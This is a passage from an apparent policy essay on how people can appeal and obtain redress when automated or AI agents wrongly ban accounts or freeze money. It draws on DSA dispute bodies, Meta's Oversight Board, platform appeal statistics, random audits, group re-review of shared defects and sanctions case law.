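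This would turn something close to Huq's position into legal doctrine, with the same weakness. The requirement to treat a major model change as a rule change is attractive because MiDAS in effect rewrote what counted as proof of fraud without anyone having to defend the new rule. But a court that defers because the audit was good may be doing so in a case where the audit missed the error. An audit should help an agency defend the design of its tool, but it should not count as evidence that a particular claimant lied.

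*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that accuracy alone does not make people accept a decision, because they also ask who gave the decision-maker its power and whether they have a credible way to have the decision reviewed. Research on courts and police supports part of this, showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority listens and explains itself. Involving a person may therefore be worthwhile even when it does not improve accuracy. But that is a weak reason to prefer an employee who defers to the software over an AI that would have found the error, and such an employee gives people false reassurance if they think somebody weighed their case.

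### Europe's dispute-settlement bodies

The firm whose decision is under appeal pays for the reviewer, whether that is an employee or an AI. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to an outside body. *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that national regulators certify these bodies, which must be "impartial and independent" and free or nearly free for users. Hughes runs one of them. Users can also complain to the platform itself, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

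*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five of the nine dispute settlement bodies that regulators had certified in eight countries by then. Several of its authors work for User Rights, a Berlin body included in the comparison.

Hughes's organisation, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 fell within its scope, and it took an average of 65 days to decide a case. It reports disagreeing with the platform in 59% of cases where it could see the content. But most of those cases came from people and organisations who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. The figures are lower for people appealing against a restriction on themselves.

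| What the user disputed | Decisions made after seeing the content | Share the centre overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removal of the user's own post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspensions are the closest of the three to the shopkeeper's freeze, but the centre could review few of them. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension. To judge a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last item that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms usually did not send it. Sometimes they said they could not find it, and sometimes they sent the short description on the user's profile, which was of little use. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Nobody outside Meta knows how it chose those cases, so the 35%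 may be a poor guide to the rest.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of all its decisions. The rule resembles Kadi II, in which an authority lost because it could not produce its evidence. But the EU's judges could annul Kadi's listing, while Article 21 bodies cannot issue binding decisions, and platforms only have to engage with them in good faith. Many users therefore won by default but stayed banned, and the centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

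Some platforms comply with recommendations far more often than others. A Romanian TikTok user lost an account over alleged hate speech. The centre saw the post, found that it had not attacked a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike from the account, which TikTok did. Eder and colleagues report that, across all the cases User Rights handled, TikTok followed the body's recommendations about the content nearly 90% of the time, while Meta's platforms did so only about 13% of the time. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and below 7% of Meta cases.

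User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but that figure includes cases decided without a full review. In two-thirds of the decisions where User Rights expected the platform to send the restricted content, the platform had not provided what a full review needed, and User Rights decided nearly all of those cases for the user. Where it did a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. Like other overturn rates, these do not show how often platforms are wrong in general.

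Platforms pay the bodies' fees, usually even when they win the case. This keeps the service cheap for users, but a body that depends on case fees has some incentive to attract cases, and users may prefer one that tends to rule in their favour. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant. The money came from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds. There is no sign that this has made the centre lenient towards Meta, which it criticises by name for withholding content.

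The centre also does not take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Many of the people who said in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them for child exploitation, one of the most damaging accusations a person can face, could not have used it.

The most useful part of the system may be the step before a decision. User Rights first forwards the complaint to the platform and lets it reverse its own decision, which settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An outside complaint apparently gets some companies to review a case properly for the first time.

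### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its hardest content decisions, and the Board chose its first cases in 2020. Unlike the Article 21 bodies, the Board can bind the company, and Meta has committed to restore a post if the Board rules that it must. The Board's wider recommendations are only advice, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, a short form the Board uses when Meta reverses itself after learning that the Board has picked the case. These users got their posts back because the Board happened to pick their cases. Because the Board picks difficult or representative cases, the share of rulings against Meta is very weak evidence of how accurate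 Meta usually is.

For everyone else, the recommendations matter more than the rulings because they can help far more people than an individual appeal. One led Meta to offer first-time offenders a short course instead of a penalty for less serious breaches. In three months of early 2025, nearly 3 million users started the course and most finished it. The Board's claims about its influence are somewhat generous, though. The five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. The annual report puts the figure at 74% of 317, but that includes recommendations in progress and those Meta says it already follows. It counts only 60 as fully implemented on published evidence, and another 47 as partly implemented.

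Until recently the Board dealt with posts rather than account bans. In June 2026 it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). On 2 December it announced a case about an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board, 2026, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*). That case will test the limits of the rule, but a case about someone Meta wrongly judged to have broken the rules would reveal more about false positives.

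Meta took steps to protect the Board's independence. Members serve fixed terms, and the Board's funding goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta can decline to pay more. In 2024 it added $30 million to cover the Board through 2027. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, was referring fewer cases, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. The next month Meta added $13 million, enough to fund the Board through 2028, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases.

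An irrevocable trust prevents the Board's funder from taking money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the funder can still consider the Board's whole record when deciding whether to give more. Members who want the Board to survive know that it depends on that decision. Nothing public shows that they have softened a ruling for this reason, and the Board's criticism in June 2026 came only days after the new funding. The UN Ombudsperson has a similar problem because the office depends on short contracts and the UN's budget.

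*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* makes the more basic objection that a private court with reasoned opinions can improve how a company uses its power without justifying why the company should have it. That is true, but it matters more for rules about political speech than for factual mistakes. The shopkeeper needs somebody who can look at a passport and release her money, which doesn't require a theory of why a payment firm may enforce sanctions.

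### What independence requires

Offices described as independent can differ greatly in what they can do for the person appealing. It is useful to compare who employs the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, who can cut off the reviewer's funds and whether the reviewer's decision takes effect. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and payment firms, contrasts with the bodies above.

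| Reviewer | Staff | Access to the record | Funding | Effect of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own appeals team | Company employees | Everything the company kept | Company budget | Can reverse at once |
| Article 21 body | Separate | What the platform chooses to send | Mainly fees from platforms | Not binding |
| Oversight Board | Separate, with fixed terms | What Meta provides | Trust that Meta tops up | Binding for the post, advisory beyond it |
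| UN Ombudsperson | Separate, on short contracts | What governments agree to share | UN budget | Removal, unless the committee unanimously objects or the Council intervenes |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Separate, under a statute | Can require documents from the firm | Levy and case fees on all firms it covers | Binds the firm if the customer accepts |

Separate staff are the easiest part to arrange but the least useful on their own. Appeals Centre Europe employs its own reviewers, but they could examine almost none of the suspensions that users brought to them. The Oversight Board has eminent members, but it writes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". A company's own team usually has the best access and can act fastest, but its members may answer to the manager who chose the enforcement agent. At a minimum, the head of that team should not have a bonus that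 depends on the number of accounts frozen.

Seeing a platform's evidence does little for an appeal body that cannot bind the platform, and a body with binding power but no evidence would have to guess. Making default decisions under Article 21 binding would address both problems. A platform that did not send its evidence within 30 days would have to restore the account until it did. The drawback is that some scammers would get their accounts back because a platform was careless, but the platform could prevent this by sending the evidence it presumably relied on. Accusations of the most serious crimes would probably need a different default, such as a fine for each day of delay.

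A levy on a whole industry is the safest of these ways to pay for review, because no single firm can end the funding by withdrawing. Case fees are fine as an addition as long as the reviewer doesn't depend on winning customers, and they give a firm a reason to settle obvious mistakes early.

The Financial Ombudsman Service meets all four tests reasonably well, and small businesses can use it for free. If it decided that the payment firm had frozen the shopkeeper's account without good reason and she accepted the decision, the firm would have to comply. But the process is slow. She must first complain to the firm and normally give it about three weeks to answer, and an investigation can then take months, so only the firm itself could have released the rent by Monday morning.

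## How can appeals work when there are millions of decisions?

The UN Ombudsperson's office accepted 112 petitions in about fifteen years. In the second half of 2025, the largest online platforms in the EU decided roughly 112 user complaints every 40 seconds. Nobody can give each of those users an interview and a written report, and many of the people a platform has wronged never complain.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

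*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms sent to the EU's database in those six months, and found faults in every platform's reporting. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 31 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Platforms' self-reported totals are therefore rough.

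Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the same period and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how it decided them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate, 30%, for the law's first two years.

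Reversal rates vary widely around the average. YouTube reversed fewer than 10% of the decisions its users complained about, while the online retailer SHEIN reversed 94%. Sellers on SHEIN may often correct a faulty listing before they complain, in which case a reversal does not mean that the first decision was wrong.

Social media platforms account for about 38 million of the decided complaints, or six for every hundred restrictions they reported. The true appeal rate is probably lower, because someone who reports a post can also complain when the platform leaves it up. Users took only 14,989 disputes further, to the outside bodies set up under Article 21. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them, but many of those findings were probably default decisions where the platform had sent no evidence.

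AI companies have fewer users to police, but their enforcement is growing quickly. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects such figures, puts Anthropic's bans for that period at 1.45 million. In the first half of 2026, bans rose to 11.4 million and appeals to 398,000.

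Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals per hundred bans in two consecutive half-years, but the overturn rate rose from 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban, but the published totals don't show which.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans, appeals or restored accounts. It covers government requests for data and the child-safety reports OpenAI sends, which numbered 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate tables for complaints. Those tables cover only the EU, and OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's ban figures.

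Medicare Advantage plans offer a useful comparison. These are private health insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. Insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it. They make these decisions in huge numbers and have to report what happens to them. A refusal is not an enforcement decision, though, since nobody suspects the patient of breaking a rule.

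Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers changed 80.7% of the decisions they reviewed, or about 380,000. If the other 3.6 million refusals had been appealed with the same success rate, insurers would have changed another 2.9 million decisions. The real number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF also notes that some initial requests may have lacked a document.

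### Who appeals and who does not

Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, suggest that people who do not appeal may still have valid complaints. In 2022 people appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 64%. Ambulance companies carry the same patients repeatedly, so they probably have staff who know how to appeal, while someone who needs one wheelchair has less reason to learn.

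The institution also influences how many people appeal. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Differences in patients' temperament are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, and its doctors may be less inclined to contest refusals by an insurer they effectively work for.

Platforms can discourage complaints by making them hard to file. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge its decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

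Organised groups can make up for some of this. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. Individuals usually acted after a clear personal loss. When the harm was spread thinly or hard to trace, public-interest groups tended to coordinate related cases, file class actions or go to regulators. The study selected well-documented cases, many of them famous, so it cannot show how often groups do this. Similarly, on a small scale, user groups helped make March 2026 the busiest month for Appeals Centre Europe, with nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025.

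The people least likely to appeal are those who never learn of the decision, like the Michigan claimants whose questionnaires went to accounts they no longer used. Others cannot wait for an answer, or fear that a complaint will draw attention to something else. A spammer who has lost an account may appeal every time, because he loses nothing by trying.

### A million decisions

To see how these habits affect an appeals system, suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 enforcement decisions and 2% are wrong. Twenty percent of the people it wronged appeal, as do 5% of the rest. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the right ones.

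| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the agent | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 4,000 | 49,000 | 53,000 |
| Reversed | 3,200 | 2,450 | 5,650 |
| Left in place | 16,800 | 977,550 | 994,350 |

These reviewers are fairly good, and wronged people are four times as likely as others to appeal, but the system still corrects only 3,200 of the 20,000 errors. Better reviewers would help little, because 16,000 of the 16,800 people left with a wrong decision never appealed and only 800 appealed and lost.

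More than two in five reversals are mistakes, because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones among the appeals. If the agent's job is to ban scammers, 2,450 scammers get their accounts back.

The overturn rate is 5,650 out of 53,000, or about 11%, which happens to match Anthropic's rate for early 2026. Different error rates can produce the same overturn rate, so the match doesn't show that 2% of Anthropic's bans are mistakes. If 10% of the agent's decisions were wrong instead of 2%, but only 3.7% of the people wronged appealed because the notices were so vague, the overturn rate would still be about 11% with everything else unchanged.

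Firms can also change their approval rate by choosing which appeals to count. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr, the blogging site Automattic owns, approved 43% of user appeals in the first half of 2025. But 19% of the appeals were duplicates, and excluding them raises the rate to 52%.

At 15 minutes each, the 53,000 appeals take 13,250 hours, or about eight people working full-time for a year. A large firm can easily afford that. Doubling the staff would let reviewers spend half an hour on each appeal, and might raise the share of wrong decisions they reverse from 80% to 90%. That would help 400 more people, but not the 16,000 who did not appeal.

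### Sorting appeals by harm

Most appeals systems deal with cases roughly in the order they arrive, so a shopkeeper who cannot pay her rent waits behind someone who has lost a joke account. Sorting cases by harm gives the most serious ones an earlier and longer review.

Spending more time on the most serious appeals leaves only slightly less for the rest. Suppose 5% of the 53,000 appeals, or 2,650, concern people who have lost their income or the use of all their money. If each of these gets an hour, the other 50,350 can still get more than 12 minutes each within the same 13,250 hours.

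Deciding who belongs in the 5% is difficult, because nearly everyone would tick a box marked "urgent". Medicare Advantage has a partial solution. An insurer normally has up to 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient has not yet had, but only 72 hours if the delay could seriously damage her health. If her doctor says it could, the insurer has to accept the shorter limit. The payment firm can instead judge urgency from its own records, which show that the shopkeeper takes all her card payments through the account and pays rent from it on the first of the month.

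Firms may prefer to sort appeals by how likely they are to succeed, since that produces the most reversals per hour. This is risky if the ranking software resembles the agent that made the decisions, because it would give a low rank to the people the agent is worst at judging. Ranking by harm avoids much of this problem, because the size of someone's loss does not depend on whether the agent was right about them.

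### Reviewing the gravest cases without an appeal

Sorting appeals doesn't help people who never file one. For the most serious decisions, an institution can start the review itself. English mental-health law has long required hospitals to refer certain detained patients to a tribunal if they have not applied to one themselves within six months, because a person who is very ill may be the least able to ask. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that rejects a patient's appeal must automatically send the file to an outside reviewer for a second stage of review.

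Suppose the firm in the hypothetical case reviews the gravest 1% of its decisions without waiting for appeals, and spends half an hour on each. Reviewing these 10,000 decisions takes 5,000 hours. If 2% of them are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of errors will correct 160, compared with only 32 if the firm had relied on appeals.

Automatic review corrects about three errors per hundred hours, compared with about 24 for ordinary appeals. It is worth the time only where a single error does great damage, such as a mistaken report to the police or a freeze on everything a person owns. The reviewer also has to contact the person, because the file may lack the evidence needed to find the error, as the shopkeeper's file lacked the wholesaler's passport.

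### Random audits

A random audit checks a sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. The American food-aid programme SNAP has used such audits for decades. Each state examines a random sample of cases every month, including households it has turned away or cut off, and federal staff check some of the state's findings.

Institutions often audit for the errors that cost them money. American law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability claims that state offices approve before paying them, but sets no such quota for claims the offices refuse. To learn how it treats innocent people, a firm has to sample its bans and freezes, which it may never do if it is worried mainly about fraud.

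The sample does not need to be large. If the hypothetical firm checks 2,000 of its million decisions, it should find about 40 wrong ones, which puts the error rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. A sample of 2,000 would be almost as precise for 100 million decisions. This supports the argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* for auditing whole systems.

An audit is only as good as its reviewers, though. The reviewers in the hypothetical case would call 32 of the 40 wrong decisions wrong, and also 98 of the 1,960 right ones. The audit would report 130 errors, or 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. If the firm has tested its reviewers on planted cases and knows how often they err, it can correct for this:

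true error rate = (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%

The firm could instead spend an hour on each sampled case, phone the person affected and have two reviewers decide separately. That might take 4,000 hours of staff time, still less than a third of the time the appeals take.

The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss defects that affect small groups. A defect that harms 50 people in a million has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. The firm can draw extra cases from groups it has reason to worry about, such as people with two jobs or very common names, but it will still miss a group that nobody thought of.

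The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the results for 23 services and found that complaint handling was among the duties that received the most negative opinions from auditors. These audits test whether a platform meets its legal duties, but they do not estimate how many users it has wrongly banned. That estimate would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the platform's agent.

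### Fixing every case with the same defect

An audit measures errors but corrects only those in the sample. Group re-review can correct far more by re-examining every decision that shares a defect once one appeal has exposed it.

Suppose the shopkeeper sends the passport and the payment firm releases her money. Most firms would close the case there. A firm that practises group re-review would ask why the match had seemed good enough, and might find that its software had ignored nationality even where the sanctions list included it. It could then:

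1. search its records for every freeze that rested on a name and birth year alone;
2. run those cases again with nationality included;
3. lift the freezes that no longer hold up, and tell the people affected;
4. give the cases with no recorded nationality to an employee.

None of those customers would have to appeal, or even know that they had grounds to.

Suppose the 20,000 errors in the hypothetical case come from ten defects of this kind, each responsible for 2,000. Each defect would lead to about 400 appeals from wronged people and 320 correct reversals. That many reversals for the same reason should be easy to spot, as long as reviewers record what was wrong with each decision. A code such as "new evidence received" would hide the pattern.

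If the firm finds all ten defects and re-runs every case they affected, it can reach the 16,800 people whom ordinary appeals did not help, including the 800 who appealed and lost. If it finds eight, it reaches 13,440 of them. Doubling the review staff helped only about 400.

Platforms rarely need a lawmaker's permission to correct a bad rule, because nearly all their moderation decisions enforce their own terms. The European Commission reports that the share was 99% in the first half of 2025.

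Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a log kept by an outside monitoring service, records that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored access to users it had incorrectly suspended and emailed them, less than three hours after it began investigating. An ordinary appeals queue would very likely have taken longer.

Some people seem to have been left out. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply sympathised with a user whose appeal had apparently gone through before the broader fix, and said that accounts still suspended probably needed individual review. (The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, which may be a mistake or refer to another incident.) In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation even though a bug had deactivated accounts the week before.

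Some of these users may have broken the rules. But reviewers who rejected appeals before anyone understood the defect may have relied on the faulty finding, so a firm that discovers a defect should reopen every appeal it rejected while the defect was active.

Sometimes nobody can re-run the cases because the evidence is bad. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, admitted to falsifying drug tests that prosecutors had used in thousands of cases. Most of the people convicted never challenged the result. In January 2017 the state's highest court refused to dismiss all the cases at once, but gave prosecutors 90 days to list the ones they would drop. That April the court dismissed more than 21,000 cases, and prosecutors kept a few hundred.

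The court had reversed the usual default by making prosecutors say which convictions they could still support. The rest were thrown out without anyone having to appeal. Many of those people had probably possessed drugs, and some had pleaded guilty, but clearing them meant that thousands of others didn't have to prove, years later, that a test was false. Releasing thousands of frozen bank accounts this way would do more harm, since a real fraudster could empty his within minutes. A bank might release small sums first and set a deadline for justifying its hold on the rest.

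### When group re-review fails

Group re-review depends on errors having a common cause. If each of the 20,000 wrong decisions had a different cause, reviewers would learn nothing about the others by correcting one. Conventional software errors tend to fall into groups, but errors by AI agents may be more mixed, because an agent can misread one invoice in a way it never repeats.

The method also fails when reviewers rely on the same faulty data or rule as the agent. Suppose one of the ten defects is a wrong birth year in a database that both the agent and the reviewers use. The reviewers can't see the error, so they reverse these decisions no more often than correct ones. The 400 appeals lead to 20 reversals, scattered among 2,450 mistaken reversals of correct decisions, and nobody notices a pattern. The other 1,980 people's accounts stay frozen. The investigators in Michigan had the same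 problem because they applied the same rules as MiDAS. Exposing such a defect takes someone with different information, such as an auditor who phones the customer, or someone with a different view of the rule, such as the tribunal member Terry Carney.

Re-running an agent is harder than re-running a formula because the agent may decide differently on the same evidence. If it froze an account the first time but not after a correction, the correction may not be the reason. The firm should run the old and new versions several times each on the recorded evidence. If the old version freezes the account in six runs out of ten and the new one never does, the defect probably mattered. If the new version would freeze the accounts of people whom the old one cleared, those are new accusations, and the firm owes each person notice and reasons as it would for any other freeze.

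Many institutions will be able to do all this but won't want to. Pi and colleagues found that organisations facing a challenge often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted further complaints or made small concessions to gain time. Helping only the person who complains, as Centrelink did when Deanna Amato sued, is one such concession. A rule could require any body that reverses a decision to record the cause, and to search for similar cases once the same cause has appeared, say, five times. Firms could evade this by recording causes vaguely, so an outside auditor would need to read a sample of the reversals.

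### Appeals written by AI

AI can help people appeal when they would otherwise give up. In 2024 Holden Karau, a software engineer in San Francisco, released Fight Health Insurance, a free tool that drafts appeals against insurers' refusals. People appeal fewer than one in eight refusals but win most of those appeals, so a tool that makes appealing easier could do a lot of good. Such a tool can explain a notice in the user's own language, point out the deadline and turn a rambling account into a clear one. With its help, the shopkeeper could write her appeal on Saturday morning without a lawyer.

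With the same tools, people can appeal without grounds and with almost no effort. If the appeal rate in the hypothetical case rises to 60% for wronged people and 40% for everyone else, reviewers receive 404,000 appeals. If they still spend 15 minutes on each, they correct 9,600 errors, three times as many as before, but they need 101,000 hours and make 19,600 mistaken reversals. With only the original 13,250 hours, they have about two minutes per appeal and are unlikely to catch 80% of the errors.

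Results would be much better if the tools warned people who had no case. If 60% of wronged people but only 10% of the others appealed, reviewers would receive 110,000 appeals and correct the same 9,600 errors in 27,500 hours. A legal-aid charity has good reason to build a tool that discourages hopeless appeals, but a company that charges for each letter does not.

Platforms already restrict people who complain too much. The Digital Services Act lets them, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, more than 1.5 million of them by YouTube. According to No AI Lockout, Google Ads also warns that filing too many appeals can stop it from processing them. Such limits will become more common as AI-written appeals spread, and they can block people who complain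 in good faith. If a defect leads reviewers to reject a woman's appeals repeatedly, she will look like someone who abuses the system, and the platform may stop processing her appeals just as she finds the right document.

Charging a fee would deter hopeless appeals too, but a person whose money is frozen may have no way to pay it. It would be better to ask people on the form which fact is wrong and what shows this, instead of giving them an empty box for an argument. The payment firm could list the three invoices and let the shopkeeper attach a document to each. It could also allow only one open appeal per decision and add anything she sends later to the same file, so that repeated letters do not take up extra places in the queue.

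A form like this makes good writing less important, which is fair to people who write badly and have no AI to help them. It also protects appellants from their AI tools' mistakes. Courts in several countries have caught people filing AI-written documents that cite nonexistent cases, and an invented rule can make a reviewer distrust an otherwise sound appeal. Forged documents are a harder problem, since AI can produce a convincing image of a passport. When a large sum is at stake, the firm will sometimes have to check with whoever issued the document.

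Structured appeals also make shared defects easier to find. If 300 people tick the same invoice date or dispute the same birth year, software can group their appeals before anyone reads them, and a reviewer can start by looking for what the cases have in common. Many such appeals together are useful evidence, even if an AI wrote all of them.

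## What should a successful appeal put right?

Suppose the shopkeeper wins her appeal on Wednesday and the payment firm unfreezes her £14,200. By then she has missed Monday's rent and lost four days of card sales, and her bank still lists her as linked to a sanctioned person.

Redress therefore has to do more than reverse the freeze. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, list forms such as restitution, compensation and guarantees that the wrong will not recur. They argue that AI rules have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected repairing it. But the shopkeeper also needs some of her money while her appeal is pending.

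### Living costs during an appeal

In December 2002 the UN Security Council let states release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, taxes, insurance, utility bills and legal fees. A state notifies the 1267 committee and can release the money unless the committee decides against it within three working days (originally 48 hours). This default favours the listed person, whereas the delisting rules of the time favoured keeping the name on the list. For unusual expenses, the state needs the committee's approval.

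Exemptions can come with harsh conditions. Britain's Treasury treated welfare benefits for the wives of men on an asset-freeze list as money for the men. It let the wives have the benefits only if they limited their cash withdrawals to £10 for each member of the household and sent the Treasury a monthly account of their purchases, with receipts. In 2010 the European Court of Justice held that the freeze did not cover these benefits.

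A person on a sanctions list can usually get no more than an exemption while their case is pending, since the EU's General Court granted no interim relief in such cases in 2025.

A payment firm could offer something similar within hours. If only one in a hundred of its flags is right, releasing £1,100 for the shopkeeper's rent would, on average, send £11 to someone who was correctly flagged. Paying the landlord directly would reduce the risk. The firm may need a government licence to release any money while the match is in doubt, so governments could issue a standing licence for small living costs in such cases.

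An enforcer can usually wait for the appeal before collecting a debt. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had run MiDAS, told people to repay pandemic benefits before it had determined whether they had appealed in time, or at all. More than 23,000 workers filed claims in the resulting lawsuit, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). Under a $55 million settlement, the agency will not collect until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver, for example because of hardship. Waiting will cost the state some money, since a few people who owe it will spend it before the agency can collect. That loss seems acceptable, because an innocent person can lose her home if the agency collects too early.

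Suspending a freeze would defeat its purpose if the person is guilty, so there is a better case for leaving it in force until someone independent has looked at the evidence. In the EU, a freeze can continue even after the person has won. The EU General Court's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union* (2019) describes how the court annulled the listing of Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, in March 2012 because the EU Council had produced no evidence that the company had worked at a secret nuclear site. But the annulment of an EU regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The Council appealed and lost, and Fulmen came off the list in December 2013, almost 21 months after it had won. An enforcer that has lost once should have to persuade a judge that the measure needs to continue.

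### Correcting every copy

Fulmen told the court that the United States had also sanctioned it in 2011, citing the EU listing as evidence. The Council replied that the American sanctions were still in force and could have hurt the company just as much as the EU's. If Fulmen was right, the EU's mistaken listing had led to American sanctions that outlasted it, and the Council was using those sanctions to argue that it owed less.

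To correct copies, a firm first has to know where they are. EU food law offers a workable model. Every food business must be able to name the businesses that supplied it and the businesses it supplied, so a warning about a bad batch can follow the same route as the food. If the payment firm sold the shopkeeper's mark to a data broker, which sold it to her bank and an insurer, each company would need to record:

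- an identifier for the original decision;
- who supplied the mark, and when;
- who received it next;
- any decision of its own that relied on the mark.

The last item is easy to overlook. If her bank cut her overdraft because of the mark, deleting the mark does not restore the overdraft, so someone has to reopen the bank's decision too.

Some existing laws help corrections reach people who received the original information. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. American credit-reporting law requires a credit bureau to notify recipients only if the person asks, and only those who received a report in the previous six months, or two years if the report was for a job. The notice might not reach others to whom those recipients passed the information.

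Each copy of a mark could also expire after, say, 30 days unless the recipient checked it with the source. An error would then eventually disappear even from the records of companies that nobody had notified. This would depend on recipients following the rule, and a real fraudster's mark might lapse because a company forgot to check.

To fix a false match, the firm has to add a record that someone has seen the passport of the wholesaler's contact and ruled him out. Deletion is not enough, because the sanctions entry is correct and he will match it again. The US Department of Homeland Security does something similar for travellers whom airlines confuse with people on a watchlist, issuing them a number they can enter when they book. The contact needs such a record more than the shopkeeper does. He has also been wrongly flagged, which may be causing trouble for every customer who pays him, and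 nobody has told him.

The people affected should also get a written statement that the decision was wrong. Ahmed Yusuf got no such statement when he came off the UN list, so he had nothing to show a bank that still associated his name with it.

### Damages for a wrongful listing

A listed person who wins annulment can get damages from the EU only by also showing that the EU seriously breached a rule that protects individuals, that the person suffered actual loss, and that the breach caused that loss.

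In 2009, the EU General Court annulled the terrorist listing of José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, because the Dutch rulings behind it were not the kind of decision the law required. He sought about €291,000 in compensation, plus a monthly sum. In *Sison v Council of the European Union* (2011), the court awarded him nothing because he had not shown a serious enough breach. The judges found the rule so new and so confusingly worded that a reasonably careful authority could have misread it.

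In November 2014, Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian power company, became the first to win damages for an EU sanctions listing. The EU Council had failed for almost three years to produce evidence for its claims, and the court did not consider this an excusable mistake. The company asked for €7.66 million and got €50,000. According to European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014), the judges' only explanation for the figure was that they had assessed the harm by what seemed just and fair. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals in 2017.

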